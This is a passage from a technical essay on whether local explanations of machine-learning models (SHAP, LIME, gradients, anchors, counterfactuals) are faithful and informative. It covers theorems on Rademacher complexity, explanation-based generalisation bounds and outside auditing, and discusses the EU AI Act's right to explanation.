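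Most importantly, the score depends on which questions count as related. Mayne and colleagues say the validity of any evaluation depends on this choice. Questions that are too similar miss how features interact, while questions that are too different require the observer to know what else the model believes. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one, that is little help in predicting whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. When the researchers allowed cases to differ in up to five features, the score for the model they tested fell as more features differed. The positive result therefore applies only to cases fairly similar to the original.

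### Why the criteria disagree

Agreeing on the narrow view would not settle which explanation is most faithful either. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a small case in which three published criteria each rank a different explanation of the same output highest. The model has four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching them off one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

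| Scores given to the four features | Mismatch with the single-feature drops (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two features go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation matches the single-feature drops exactly but comes last on the other two criteria. All the numbers are exact, so sampling error cannot be the cause. The literature calls the middle criterion "sufficiency", but it is not the measure that Dasgupta and colleagues propose.

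Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general demand for accuracy leaves three things open: what a reader should take the explanation to claim, which comparison inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They show that eight existing criteria differ only in these choices. For example, a list of scores could be a forecast of what happens when each feature changes or a way to pick out the most important features, and nothing in the list indicates which. They conclude that the choice has to be based on what the explanation is used for.

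Shanklin and colleagues use as their test case the notice that American lenders must send to refused applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved one. Their example uses an approved applicant who is comfortably above the threshold. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison with someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

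Other choices are harder to settle. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove the full 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues see arguments on both sides and leave the question open.

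This seems a sensible way to choose among criteria, but none of the eight checks how the model treats other people. They all compare the explained input with altered copies of itself. An explanation of the Mill Lane refusal could score well on them without showing that the model approves the other nine residents.

### Who chooses the related inputs?

Even if the set of related inputs is widened to every input the model is likely to meet, that set depends on where and when people use the model. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that this affects every local explanation method. For example, an explanation of an animal classifier can safely leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also divided their census records into two groups, with a much larger share of high earners in the second. The method with the highest consistency depended on who was in the group, with Anchors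 highest in the first (0.93) and SHAP with rounded scores highest in the second (0.89).

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, turns this dependence into a theorem. Take a simplified explanation whose average loss on the usual distribution P is within ε₀ of the loss of some reference model. Suppose there is a region A where the explanation does worse than the reference by at least δ on average. Now mix in extra inputs from that region, with weight λ:

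P̃ = (1 − λ)·P + λ·P(· | A).

On the new distribution, the explanation's loss exceeds the reference's by at least

λδ − ε₀.

The result follows because the new excess is (1 − λ) times the old excess, which is at least −ε₀, plus λ times the excess in the region, which is at least δ.

Li's paper defines "faithfulness" as closeness to the true relationship between features and outcomes. The algebra works equally well for closeness to the model being explained. If the line 2x is used to explain the spike model, its average error is about 0.015 over the whole range, but about 0.25 between 0.47 and 0.53, where the memorised label has its effect. With λ = 0.5, the average error rises to 0.13, almost nine times as much. So even an explanation that describes the model's general behaviour well can fail if inputs near the memorised example become common.

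The theorem assumes that a region like A exists. Li argues that one must exist, because any explanation simpler than the model has to differ from it somewhere. This is right if "simpler" means that the two compute different functions. But a network with a million parameters can compute a straight line, in which case a slope and an intercept describe the network without error under every distribution.

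Li proposes combining many explanations that are all close to the truth and useful for prediction, arguing that a feature that recurs across many accurate models probably reflects the population rather than an accident of one fit. This may well help someone who wants to learn about the data. It is unsuitable for someone who has to rely on one overfitted model, because combining explanations tends to remove the accidents of fit that affect that model's predictions. The combined explanation is also still a simplification, so the theorem applies to it.

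A stricter definition makes people state which inputs an explanation must hold for, and explanations that fail on those inputs no longer count as faithful. But the right inputs depend on the user. A refused applicant cares about versions of their own file that they could achieve, while an auditor cares about next year's applicants. An explanation that is faithful on a narrow set of inputs can still be unrepresentative of the model's general behaviour. If the set must cover the whole range, no straight line is a faithful explanation of the spike model at x = 0.51, and the explainer would have to describe both the trend and the spike.

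Checking an explanation against the stricter definition also means running the model on the related inputs. Those runs provide direct evidence of how the model treats the inputs, and that evidence does not come from the explanation.

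## What can one explanation rule out about the model elsewhere?

Many readers cannot run a model on other inputs, so they have to base any conclusion about those inputs on one prediction, one explanation and what they already knew about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out when an explanation adds anything to such conclusions in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They compare the functions the model could be before the reader sees the explanation with those it could still be afterwards.

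### Which functions are left?

Start with a set F that contains every function the model might be, given what the reader knows in advance. If the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, F contains every decision tree. The prediction at the input x₀ then removes every function that gives a different output there:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

The explanation removes the functions that would have received a different explanation at x₀:

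F_explain = {g in F_predict : g has the same explanation at x₀ as f}.

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict. This is a low bar, because removing a single function is enough. Both sets are usually infinite, so counting their members doesn't show how much the explanation has achieved. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity instead, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many repetitions:

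R_n(F) = E[ sup over g in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·g(xᵢ) ].

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ, and "sup" means the highest value that functions in the set reach or approach. A set of one function has zero complexity, since random labels agree with its outputs as often as they disagree, on average. If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the maximum complexity is 1, and a set reaches it if it contains, for each pattern of labels, a function that outputs that pattern. The image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained to 100% accuracy on random labels evidently came from a set with high complexity.

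An explanation is informative if

R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

For n = 1, the complexity is half the gap between the highest and lowest outputs that functions in the set can give at an input, averaged over all inputs. An informative explanation narrows that gap.

An explanation that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but worthless, and it counts as trivial because F_predict already takes the output into account. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with explanations that select part of an input, such as a phrase from a review. A common test deletes everything else and checks that the prediction stays the same. Some selection always passes, because the whole input does, but for some tasks the passing selections provide no information about the classifier.

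Gradients of decision trees show why "non-trivial" is too weak. A tree's output changes only at its cuts, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A gradient of zero excludes only the trees with a cut exactly at x₀. For any such tree, moving the cut slightly gives another tree that has the same output as the original on every sampled input and a gradient of zero at x₀. The explanation is therefore non-trivial but not informative.

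### Straight lines and wiggly lines

If the reader knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, the prediction at 0.5 fixes one point on the line. At another input x, the output can be up to |x − 0.5| above or below that prediction. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this distance averages 0.25, so R₁(F_predict) = 0.25. Adding the gradient gives the slope, so only one line is possible and the complexity drops to zero. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is informative for linear functions in any number of dimensions.

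If the reader instead knows only that the model is smooth and stays within 0.01 of such a line, the model may have tiny, steep wiggles. The complexity is then 0.27 after the prediction and still 0.27 after the gradient, because the gradient describes the wiggle at 0.5, which could sit on a line with any of the permitted slopes. A second prediction, at x = 1, would cut the complexity to 0.025 or less, because two well-separated points nearly determine the line.

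The proof that the gradient adds nothing works by altering a function only around the explained input:

1. Draw the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a coin for each label.
2. Take any function g that gives the right prediction at x₀, whatever its slope there.
3. Choose a distance ε small enough that none of the sampled inputs lies within ε of x₀. This is possible with probability 1, because a sample from a continuous distribution almost never contains x₀ itself.
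4. Build a new function that equals f within ε/2 of x₀, equals g beyond ε, and joins the two smoothly in between.
5. The new function has the same value and gradient as f at x₀, so it belongs to F_explain. It also has the same values as g at every sampled input, so it fits the random labels exactly as well as g does.

Every function in F_predict therefore has a counterpart in F_explain that fits the labels equally well, and the two complexities are equal. The same argument applies to the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Günther and colleagues reach the same conclusion for polynomials of any degree by finding one that fits the labels and has the required value and gradient at x₀.

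Step 4 is crucial because the join may have to be very abrupt, and the argument fails if the reader knows that the model cannot change that fast. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when F limits both the slope and the rate at which the slope changes. Polynomials with limited degree and coefficients meet both conditions. Limiting the slope alone is not enough, because a function with modest slopes can still change direction abruptly.

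An "informative" explanation can still tell us very little. Suppose again that slopes lie between −1 and 1, and that the gradient at 0.5 is zero. Let β be the fastest rate at which the slope can change. The prediction alone leaves a complexity of 0.25 for every β. With both the prediction and the gradient, the complexity depends on β as follows.

| Limit β on how fast the slope changes | Complexity after the gradient | Reduction |
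|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight lines) | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.042 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.203 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.245 | 2% |
| 6,000 | 0.2499 | 0.03% |

The gradient is informative in every row, but it is practically useless in the last one, where the slope of the spike model changes at a rate of 6,000 at the top of its spike. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives only a yes-or-no answer and that nobody yet knows which values of β are low enough to be useful. They also note that image classifiers can be accurate and still have low curvature, so limiting β does not restrict a developer to very simple models.

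### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

A gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small region around the input, so it reveals nothing about the rest of the model. SHAP uses predictions from across the input space. An anchor is a rule that covers a whole region, and its precision is the share of inputs in that region that get the same label as the explained input. A counterfactual explanation gives an input that gets a different label. It is "strong" if it is the closest such input, which guarantees that everything closer has the original label, and "weak" if it need not be the closest.

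| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, any polynomial, or a line with tiny wiggles | linear, or a function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | a tree of limited depth, or constant on each cell of a known grid |
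| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with limited slope (if the output at the counterfactual is given) |
| Strong counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The results assume that the inputs have a continuous distribution, and some of the positive ones require a sufficiently large n.

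The proof for SHAP works because the scores at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the applicant at x₀ has an income of exactly €31,407.52, almost no other real applicant has the same income. A deep tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sampled applicant and output any label inside it, without including any input that shares a feature value with x₀. It can then adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average, so that it fits the random labels and has the required SHAP scores.

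This holds even for models that seem ideal for SHAP. If a model adds up one function per feature, each SHAP score is exactly that feature's contribution minus its average contribution. But if those functions can be arbitrarily deep trees, you can't use the contribution of one income to infer anything about the contribution of a slightly higher one.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose a table records every salary in both euros and dollars, so the two values always match for real applicants. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on impossible combinations, such as a high salary in euros with a low one in dollars. Changing the model's outputs for those combinations changes the scores without changing any real applicant's prediction. Günther and colleagues give a two-feature example in which this makes the scores uninformative, even on a known grid.

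LIME is not in the table, but its scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs for altered copies, so tiny boxes and compensating changes should make it fail too. Calculating more carefully would not help, because the theorems already assume exact explanations. *The Query Channel* (2026) reports that, in practice, the random masking used by LIME and KernelSHAP, the common approximation to SHAP, may also fail to recover a valid simple explanation even where one exists.

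Explanations that hold over a region rule out more. An anchor with a precision of 1 excludes every function that gives a different label on more than a negligible share of the region, and a strong counterfactual does something similar for a ball around x₀. Gradients can also come with a guarantee over a region. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as an explanation with a radius r and a number δ, such that explanations within distance r of x₀ change at a rate of at most δ. This makes the gradient informative if the reader also knows a limit on the model's slopes. In the spike model, a developer could truthfully promise an almost constant slope within 0.1 of x = 0.2, but not within 0.1 of x = 0.51.

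Random sampling is not enough to prove that an explanation's claim about a region is true. If a thousand random inputs from an anchor's region all get the same label, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 0.3% of the region, but not that there are none. The outside auditors that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider also face this limit, though a developer who can inspect the model is better able to check the claim. Practical counterfactual methods search for a nearby input with a different label, but do not guarantee that no closer one exists.

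For texts and molecules, explanations with such a guarantee may not exist. If a classifier labels the review "great" positive and "not great" negative, no phrase from the first review can guarantee a positive label, because the second review contains the same phrase. Weinbauer and colleagues looked for pairs like this in ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and written opinions, and found them in nine. If a classifier reproduces the labels in any of those nine, no explainer can always select a part of the input that guarantees the label.

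### How much does "not informative" mean?

Despite the result for anchors, an anchor that is not informative can still help someone predict the model's decisions. In the lender example, the model refuses 18 of the 20 applicants with debts above half of their income, so the anchor "debts above half of income" has a precision of 0.9. This anchor is not informative if the model could be any decision tree. But someone who knows the rule and its precision can predict that applicants it covers will be refused, and will be right 90% of the time if future applicants resemble past ones.

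The discrepancy arises because Rademacher complexity picks the best function after drawing the inputs and labels. Among all the trees for which the rule has a precision of 0.9, there is always one whose exceptions fall exactly where they are needed to match the random labels. A real model is fixed before the next applicant arrives, so its exceptions don't depend on who that applicant is. An anchor can therefore be useful for prediction without being informative in this technical sense.

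The result for gradients doesn't have this weakness. The altered function differs from g only within ε of x₀, and ε can be arbitrarily small. So for any function that gives the right prediction at x₀, there is another that also has the right gradient there and is identical to the first on, say, 99.9999% of inputs. If the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at x₀ doesn't help predict its output at some other input.

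SHAP falls in between. Its scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so the reader can work out the average. For arbitrarily deep trees, the construction with tiny boxes suggests that the reader learns almost nothing else about other inputs.

The average is the only information that Günther and colleagues use to prove that SHAP is informative for shallow trees and for known grids. A lender could provide that information by publishing a single number. They state that their definition of informativeness does not specify what the information is or how to extract it, and they regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

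The positive results can also require enormous samples. A forest that averages 1,000 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 6,000, so the theorem about trees of limited depth applies to it. But the proof needs at least 2^K sampled inputs for trees of depth K, and 2^6000 has more than 1,800 digits. A known limit on depth is therefore of little use unless the limit is small.

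### What does this have to do with overfitting?

These theorems depend on what the reader already knows about the model, not on its training or test error.

Günther and colleagues mention one possible starting set that contains all differentiable functions passing through a given set of training points. This is what a reader knows if the developer says only that the model is smooth and fits its training data perfectly. The proof about gradients also applies to this set, with the one change that the altered region around x₀ must avoid the training points as well as the sampled ones. The gradient is then uninformative, whether the labels were accurate or full of errors.

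A good test score does not make the gradient at one input informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the reader also knows that the model is wrong on fewer than 5% of new inputs. Many different functions meet that condition, and each can be altered in a tiny region around the explained input to match the model's gradient there. The alteration barely changes the function's error rate, which can therefore stay below 5%. The test score may reveal a lot about the model's general behaviour, but the gradient adds nothing to it. By contrast, the linear model that memorised 100 coin tosses is badly overfitted, but anyone who knows that it is linear can tell from its gradient at one input how its output changes everywhere.

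Overfitting affects which assumptions are reasonable. Suppose two training inputs 0.01 apart have labels of 1.0 and 1.6, and a smooth model reproduces both. Its slope must reach at least 60 somewhere between them, so a reader who knows this cannot assume that slopes stay between −1 and 1. Fitting noise tends to create such steep stretches, and so tends to rule out the assumptions under which a gradient would be most useful.

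However, the assumed set may be far larger than necessary. A reader who knows how training selects among the functions a model could represent can start with fewer of them. Haas and colleagues prove a result of this kind for kernel methods trained by gradient descent from a starting function of zero. These methods have a norm, a number that is larger for functions with larger derivatives. At every stage of training, the learned function's norm is no larger than that of the smoothest function of the same kind that fits all the training labels exactly. Someone with the kernel and the training data could calculate this limit and discard every function whose norm exceeds it. If the kernel is smooth enough, the limit also restricts slopes and curvature, so the gradient would become informative.

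This seems the best objection to applying the negative results directly to trained models. However, noisy labels make even the smoothest function that fits them less smooth, so the limit is loosest where overfitting is most likely. The result also holds only approximately for very wide neural networks, and a refused applicant will have neither the kernel nor the training data.

A developer has both, and usually the model as well. Strictly, F then contains one function, so every explanation is trivial because there is nothing left to exclude. But a developer who has a network's millions of weights may not know which features drive a particular prediction, and a list of scores could help. The framework doesn't capture this benefit because it measures what follows logically from an explanation, and people rarely work out everything that follows from what they have. Günther and colleagues say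 their results also apply to developers debugging their own models, which seems right only if the developer treats the model as a black box.

Günther and colleagues respond to the objection that a local explanation is only meant to be local. They reply that local methods examine the model at other inputs to produce their scores, so the scores necessarily restrict what the model can be, and that a method is hard to judge if every explanation stands alone. This is a good reason to ask what explanations reveal about other inputs, but it doesn't show that an explanation that reveals nothing about them is useless to the person who received it. They add that several uninformative explanations remain uninformative together, but that claim concerns explanations at many points, which is a separate question.

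### Does EU law require informative explanations?

Günther and colleagues argue that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine that such methods in their current form are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and believe that this applies under the European Union's AI Act.

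Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has the right to obtain from the organisation "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

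This wording does not obviously require information about how the model treats other inputs. Describing the system's role might mean saying whether its score decided the outcome or a loan officer considered the score along with an interview, which no gradient or SHAP score could show. The main elements of a decision are particular to that decision, and an accurate local explanation might identify them. The article doesn't name any explanation method, so the theorems alone do not show that SHAP or LIME would fail to satisfy the article.

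The force of Günther and colleagues' conclusion depends largely on what makes an explanation "meaningful" under Article 86. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If an applicant's file wrongly lists three missed payments, she mainly needs to know that they counted. An applicant who suspects that the lender refuses people because they live in Mill Lane needs to know how the model treats other Mill Lane residents and similar people who live elsewhere. The conclusion has much more force if Article 86 covers this second kind of challenge.

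The right is also fairly narrow. According to a commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be limited because it applies only to high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the EU's data protection law. It is unclear when the right takes effect. Under the original Act, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). An amendment then postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right itself seems to apply already. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

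The case against local explanations is stronger for other parts of the Act. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, list duties to document a high-risk system's logic and performance and to tell users about its capabilities and limitations. These duties concern the whole system, so a provider could not meet them with an explanation that covers one prediction and rules out almost nothing about the others.

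Sovrano and colleagues are more favourable to SHAP. On a scale from 1 to 5, they give it 5 both for including only features that influence the output and for leaving out only irrelevant ones, while LIME gets 2 on both. ChatGPT produced the initial scores, which the researchers then revised using the literature, and they warn that the results do not prove legal compliance. Their ratings are compatible with the theorems, because a method can correctly identify the features behind one output without showing what the model does with any other applicant.

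## Do accurate explanations at many points show that a model has not overfitted?

A collection of explanations could reveal things that no single explanation does. If a simple explanation fits the model well at every input an engineer tries, the engineer might conclude that the model has learned something simple and has not just memorised its training data. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, prove a theorem that supports this inference under certain conditions, the most important being that the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap.

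### Scoring a whole collection

Write g_x for the surrogate that explains the model f at input x. A common score for a collection of explanations is neighbourhood fidelity,

NF = E[(f(x′) − g_x(x′))²].

Here x is a real input, x′ is an altered copy from its neighbourhood, and E averages over both. The score is a squared error, so lower is better despite the name. Li and colleagues use a variant that they call mirrored neighbourhood fidelity,

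MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²].

The explanation now comes from the altered copy x′, and the comparison with the model takes place at the real input x.

This swap matters when a model behaves oddly on inputs that never occur. An example from Li and colleagues has two features, and the second is zero for every real input. The model is

f(x) = x₁ − β·x₁·x₂²,

so on real inputs it simply outputs x₁. Suppose that β is 10 and that the explainer makes copies of the point (0, 0) by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features. The linear explanation with the best NF then gives x₁ a weight of 1 − β = −9. That is the best linear fit to the copies, but it has the wrong sign for real inputs. An explanation fitted to minimise MNF gives x₁ a weight of 1.

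Li and colleagues acknowledge that MNF has weaknesses too. If a third feature, x₃, always equals x₁, the explanations x₁, x₃ and 2x₃ − x₁ all get a perfect score, even if the model uses only x₁. Where data are sparse, an explanation fitted this way mostly reflects the model's behaviour in denser areas nearby. This could be serious in medicine, where rare cases may matter most.

### From explanation error to test error

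The theorem concerns a model trained on m examples, and all its errors are mean squared errors. With high probability over the choice of training examples,

test error ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × MNF + 4 × MNF on the training inputs + C.

C is a penalty for complexity. Apart from a small term that depends on the chosen probability, it equals

C = 16·B·ρ·R·(ln m + 1).

All outputs and labels lie between −B and B. R, a version of Rademacher complexity, measures how well the simple functions used as explanations can fit random labels. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap.

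The proof compares the model with its explanations, and the explanations with the correct outputs.

1. For any three numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − c)² + 2(c − b)². So the model's test error is at most 2 × MNF plus twice the test error that the explanations would have if someone used them to make predictions.
2. The explanations are simple, so their test error can exceed their training error by only a limited amount, which depends on ρ and R.
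3. By the same inequality, the explanations' training error is at most twice their MNF on the training inputs plus twice the model's training error.

Many standard bounds on test error are useless for large neural networks because these networks can fit random labels. This theorem requires only the explanations to be simple, so the model can be arbitrarily complex. It also needs no held-out labels. MNF compares explanations with the model's own outputs, so it can be estimated from extra unlabelled inputs.

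### Overlapping and separate neighbourhoods

Li and colleagues call ρ the neighbourhood disjointedness factor and define it as

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m)·Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′,

where pᵢ is the probability density of the neighbourhood around training input i. They show that ρ always lies between 1 and √m.

With m = 100, the integral ranges from 1 to 10. If all 100 neighbourhoods coincide, they share one density p. The expression under the root is then 100p²/100 = p², so the integral is 1, because p is a density. If no neighbourhoods overlap, at most one density p is above zero at any point, and the root there is p/10. Each neighbourhood then adds 1/10 to the integral, for a total of 10.

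Li and colleagues also calculate the values in between for a simplified case, with uniform neighbourhoods that each contain the same share λ of all inputs. In this case ρ = 1/√λ, which gives the following values for 100 training examples.

| Share of inputs in each neighbourhood | Training inputs in each | ρ | ρ/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 1.00 |

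The last column matters because R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m as the training set grows. If the neighbourhoods keep a fixed size, ρ stays constant and C shrinks with R. If they stay separate, ρ grows as fast as R shrinks, so more data never makes the bound useful.

A model that has learned nothing shows why the theorem must fail in that case. Each of 100 borrowers has a label of +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, and is described by a single number between 0 and 1. The model splits that range into 100 intervals, each containing one borrower, and gives every new applicant the label of the borrower in the same interval. The explanation for each prediction is a constant, either "everyone in this interval gets +1" or the same statement with −1, and the interval is its neighbourhood.

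Each of these explanations is exactly right throughout its neighbourhood. MNF is zero on both training and new inputs, and the training error is zero. But the labels of new applicants are also decided by coin toss, so the model is wrong half the time and its mean squared error is 2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The first three terms of the bound are zero, so C must be at least 2 for the theorem to hold. C is about 90, which makes the bound uninformative, because the squared error between numbers in this range cannot exceed 4.

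Shrinking the neighbourhoods to single points has the same effect for any model whatsoever, because MNF is then zero and ρ is √m.

The constants in the theorem are large even in the best case, when explanations are constant and neighbourhoods overlap fully. C is then about 9 for 100 examples, and it takes about 1,000 examples to bring it below 4. So the theorem is more useful for showing what test error depends on than for calculating it. Li and colleagues also present its value as theoretical. With a reasonable number of held-out labels, it is better to measure the test error directly.

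### Accurate, wide and still overfitted

Wide neighbourhoods are not enough to rule out overfitting either. For the linear model that memorised 100 coin tosses, one linear explanation holds everywhere, so MNF is zero, all the neighbourhoods can coincide, and ρ is 1. This is consistent with the theorem because linear functions with 100 weights can fit any labels for 100 borrowers, which makes R large. To rule out overfitting, the explanations must also be simple relative to the amount of training data. Otherwise, they show only that the model behaves regularly, which is also possible for a model that is badly wrong.

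A lack of accurate local explanations does not show that a model has overfitted, either. Li and colleagues write that a model which is hard to explain locally will generalise badly, but an upper bound on test error cannot establish this, because the error can be low even when the bound is high. For example, the classifier that separates three concentric spheres makes no mistakes, although any reasonably accurate linear explanation of it covers a tiny share of inputs.

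Finally, MNF is an average, so a large error at one memorised example can have little effect on it. If someone explains every prediction of the spike model with the line 2x, the mean squared error is tiny, although the line misses the model's output by 0.6 at the memorised example.

### Do the explanations themselves overfit?

Li and colleagues prove a second theorem, about explainer overfitting. LIME can reduce this problem by drawing more altered copies of an input, as many as computing time allows. Other methods, such as MAPLE and RL-LIM, fit all their explanations to one fixed sample of real inputs, giving more weight to sample members near the input being explained. If few members are near, the explanation may fit those few and fail on the next input.

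For a fixed model f and an explanation sample of size m, the theorem states that, with high probability,

MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the sample + a complexity term proportional to ρ·R·ln m.

The factor ρ has the same effect as before. Tiny neighbourhoods contain few sample points, so an explanation can match the model on all of them by chance. Very wide neighbourhoods avoid this, but a simple function may then be unable to fit the model at all. Neighbourhoods should therefore not be too narrow if the explanations are meant to predict the model's outputs at new inputs.

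This inequality does not involve correct labels, so a model that has memorised coin tosses can have explanations that remain perfectly accurate on new inputs, as the interval example shows. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021), a less technical article about the work, therefore presents the two theorems as answers to separate questions.

Li and colleagues point out that the two theorems cannot be combined by replacing the MNF on new inputs in the theorem about test error with the MNF on the training inputs. The theorem about explanations requires a model that was fixed before the sample was drawn, whereas the theorem about test error concerns a model trained on that sample. The theorem about explanations also applies only indirectly to existing methods. MAPLE, for example, minimises an error based on NF, so it controls MNF only implicitly. Both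 theorems cover the average explanation, so neither guarantees anything about a particular one.

### What the regression experiments found

Li and colleagues tested parts of this on several regression datasets from UCI's public archive of machine-learning data. They trained neural networks and explained them with linear functions, using a bell-shaped neighbourhood of width σ around each input. All features had a standard deviation of 1.

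They first measured how ρ grows with the number of examples, m. It grew quickly for narrow neighbourhoods. But at some intermediate widths, around σ = 1 according to Nagarajan and Li, it grew roughly as m^0.2, and MNF had not yet risen sharply. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in data multiplies ρ by about 2.5, compared with 10 for separate neighbourhoods. The complexity term therefore shrinks with more data, but slowly. If ρ equalled m^0.2 exactly, it would take roughly 750,000 examples to bring C below 4, even with constant explanations.

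To measure explainer overfitting, Li and colleagues split the held-out inputs into two halves, fitted explanations to one half and checked them on the other. The explanations did worse on the second half, and on most datasets the gap narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened, as the theorem predicts. The error on the first half rose steadily with width, while the error on the second half fell over some ranges. On two datasets, Day and Music, the error on the second half instead rose at small widths, then dropped and levelled off. Day is close to linear, so they suggest that one linear function for the whole dataset already fits the model well. They suspect something similar for Music.

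These experiments did not compare overfitted models with ones that had not overfitted, so they do not test whether models with accurate explanations also have low test error. The closest evidence comes from *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), whose training set-up Li and colleagues reused. That study adds a training penalty that makes a network easier to approximate with local linear functions, and the table compares networks trained with and without it. Explanation error is the NF of LIME's explanations, and both errors were measured on test data.

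| Dataset | Examples | Features | Explanation error, without → with penalty | Test error, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 392 | 7 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Housing | 506 | 11 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Music | 1,059 | 69 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | 11 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 102 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.49 → 0.46 |
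| MSD (songs) | 515,345 | 90 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.583 → 0.557 |

The explanations improved on every dataset. The study reports lower test error on Communities, MSD and Day (omitted from the table because all its errors are tiny), and similar test error on the rest. The most striking result is on the wine data, where explanation error fell by a factor of 13 but the model predicted wine quality about as poorly as before.

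One likely reason is that the neighbourhoods are small. The study measured explanation error on copies of each wine with added noise (σ = 0.1). With 11 features, a copy typically lies about 0.33 from the original, while two randomly chosen wines are typically about 4.7 apart, so many of these neighbourhoods probably contain no other wine. The results also don't include training errors, so they can't show whether the penalty specifically reduced overfitting.

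Li and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse with more features. For images, the commonly used neighbourhoods may barely overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

### Can an outsider check the explanations?

In the cases so far, somebody could measure how well the explanations fit, as a developer can by running the model on more inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider people who can't run the model and have no reason to trust the developer. Their example is a company that uses a model to screen job applicants and wants to appear fair, which gives it a motive to supply misleading explanations.

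The auditor in their framework might be a group of applicants who pool their records. For each of n people, the auditor sees their data, the decision and the explanation, including the region it covers. The auditor picks a tolerance γ, such as 10%, and tries to estimate what fraction of the explanations disagree with the model on at least γ of their region.

The only useful evidence about an explanation comes from other people in its region. If a region contains one applicant in a million and the auditor has 1,000 records, the chance that any of the other records falls in the region is about 0.1%. The auditor could almost never tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.

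One could hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not work in general. Let λ be the smallest share of inputs that any region contains, and let ε be the larger of the two errors the auditor will tolerate, one in the threshold γ and one in the final estimate. If the auditor has no more than

n = c₀ / (ε·λ^(1 − c₁ε))

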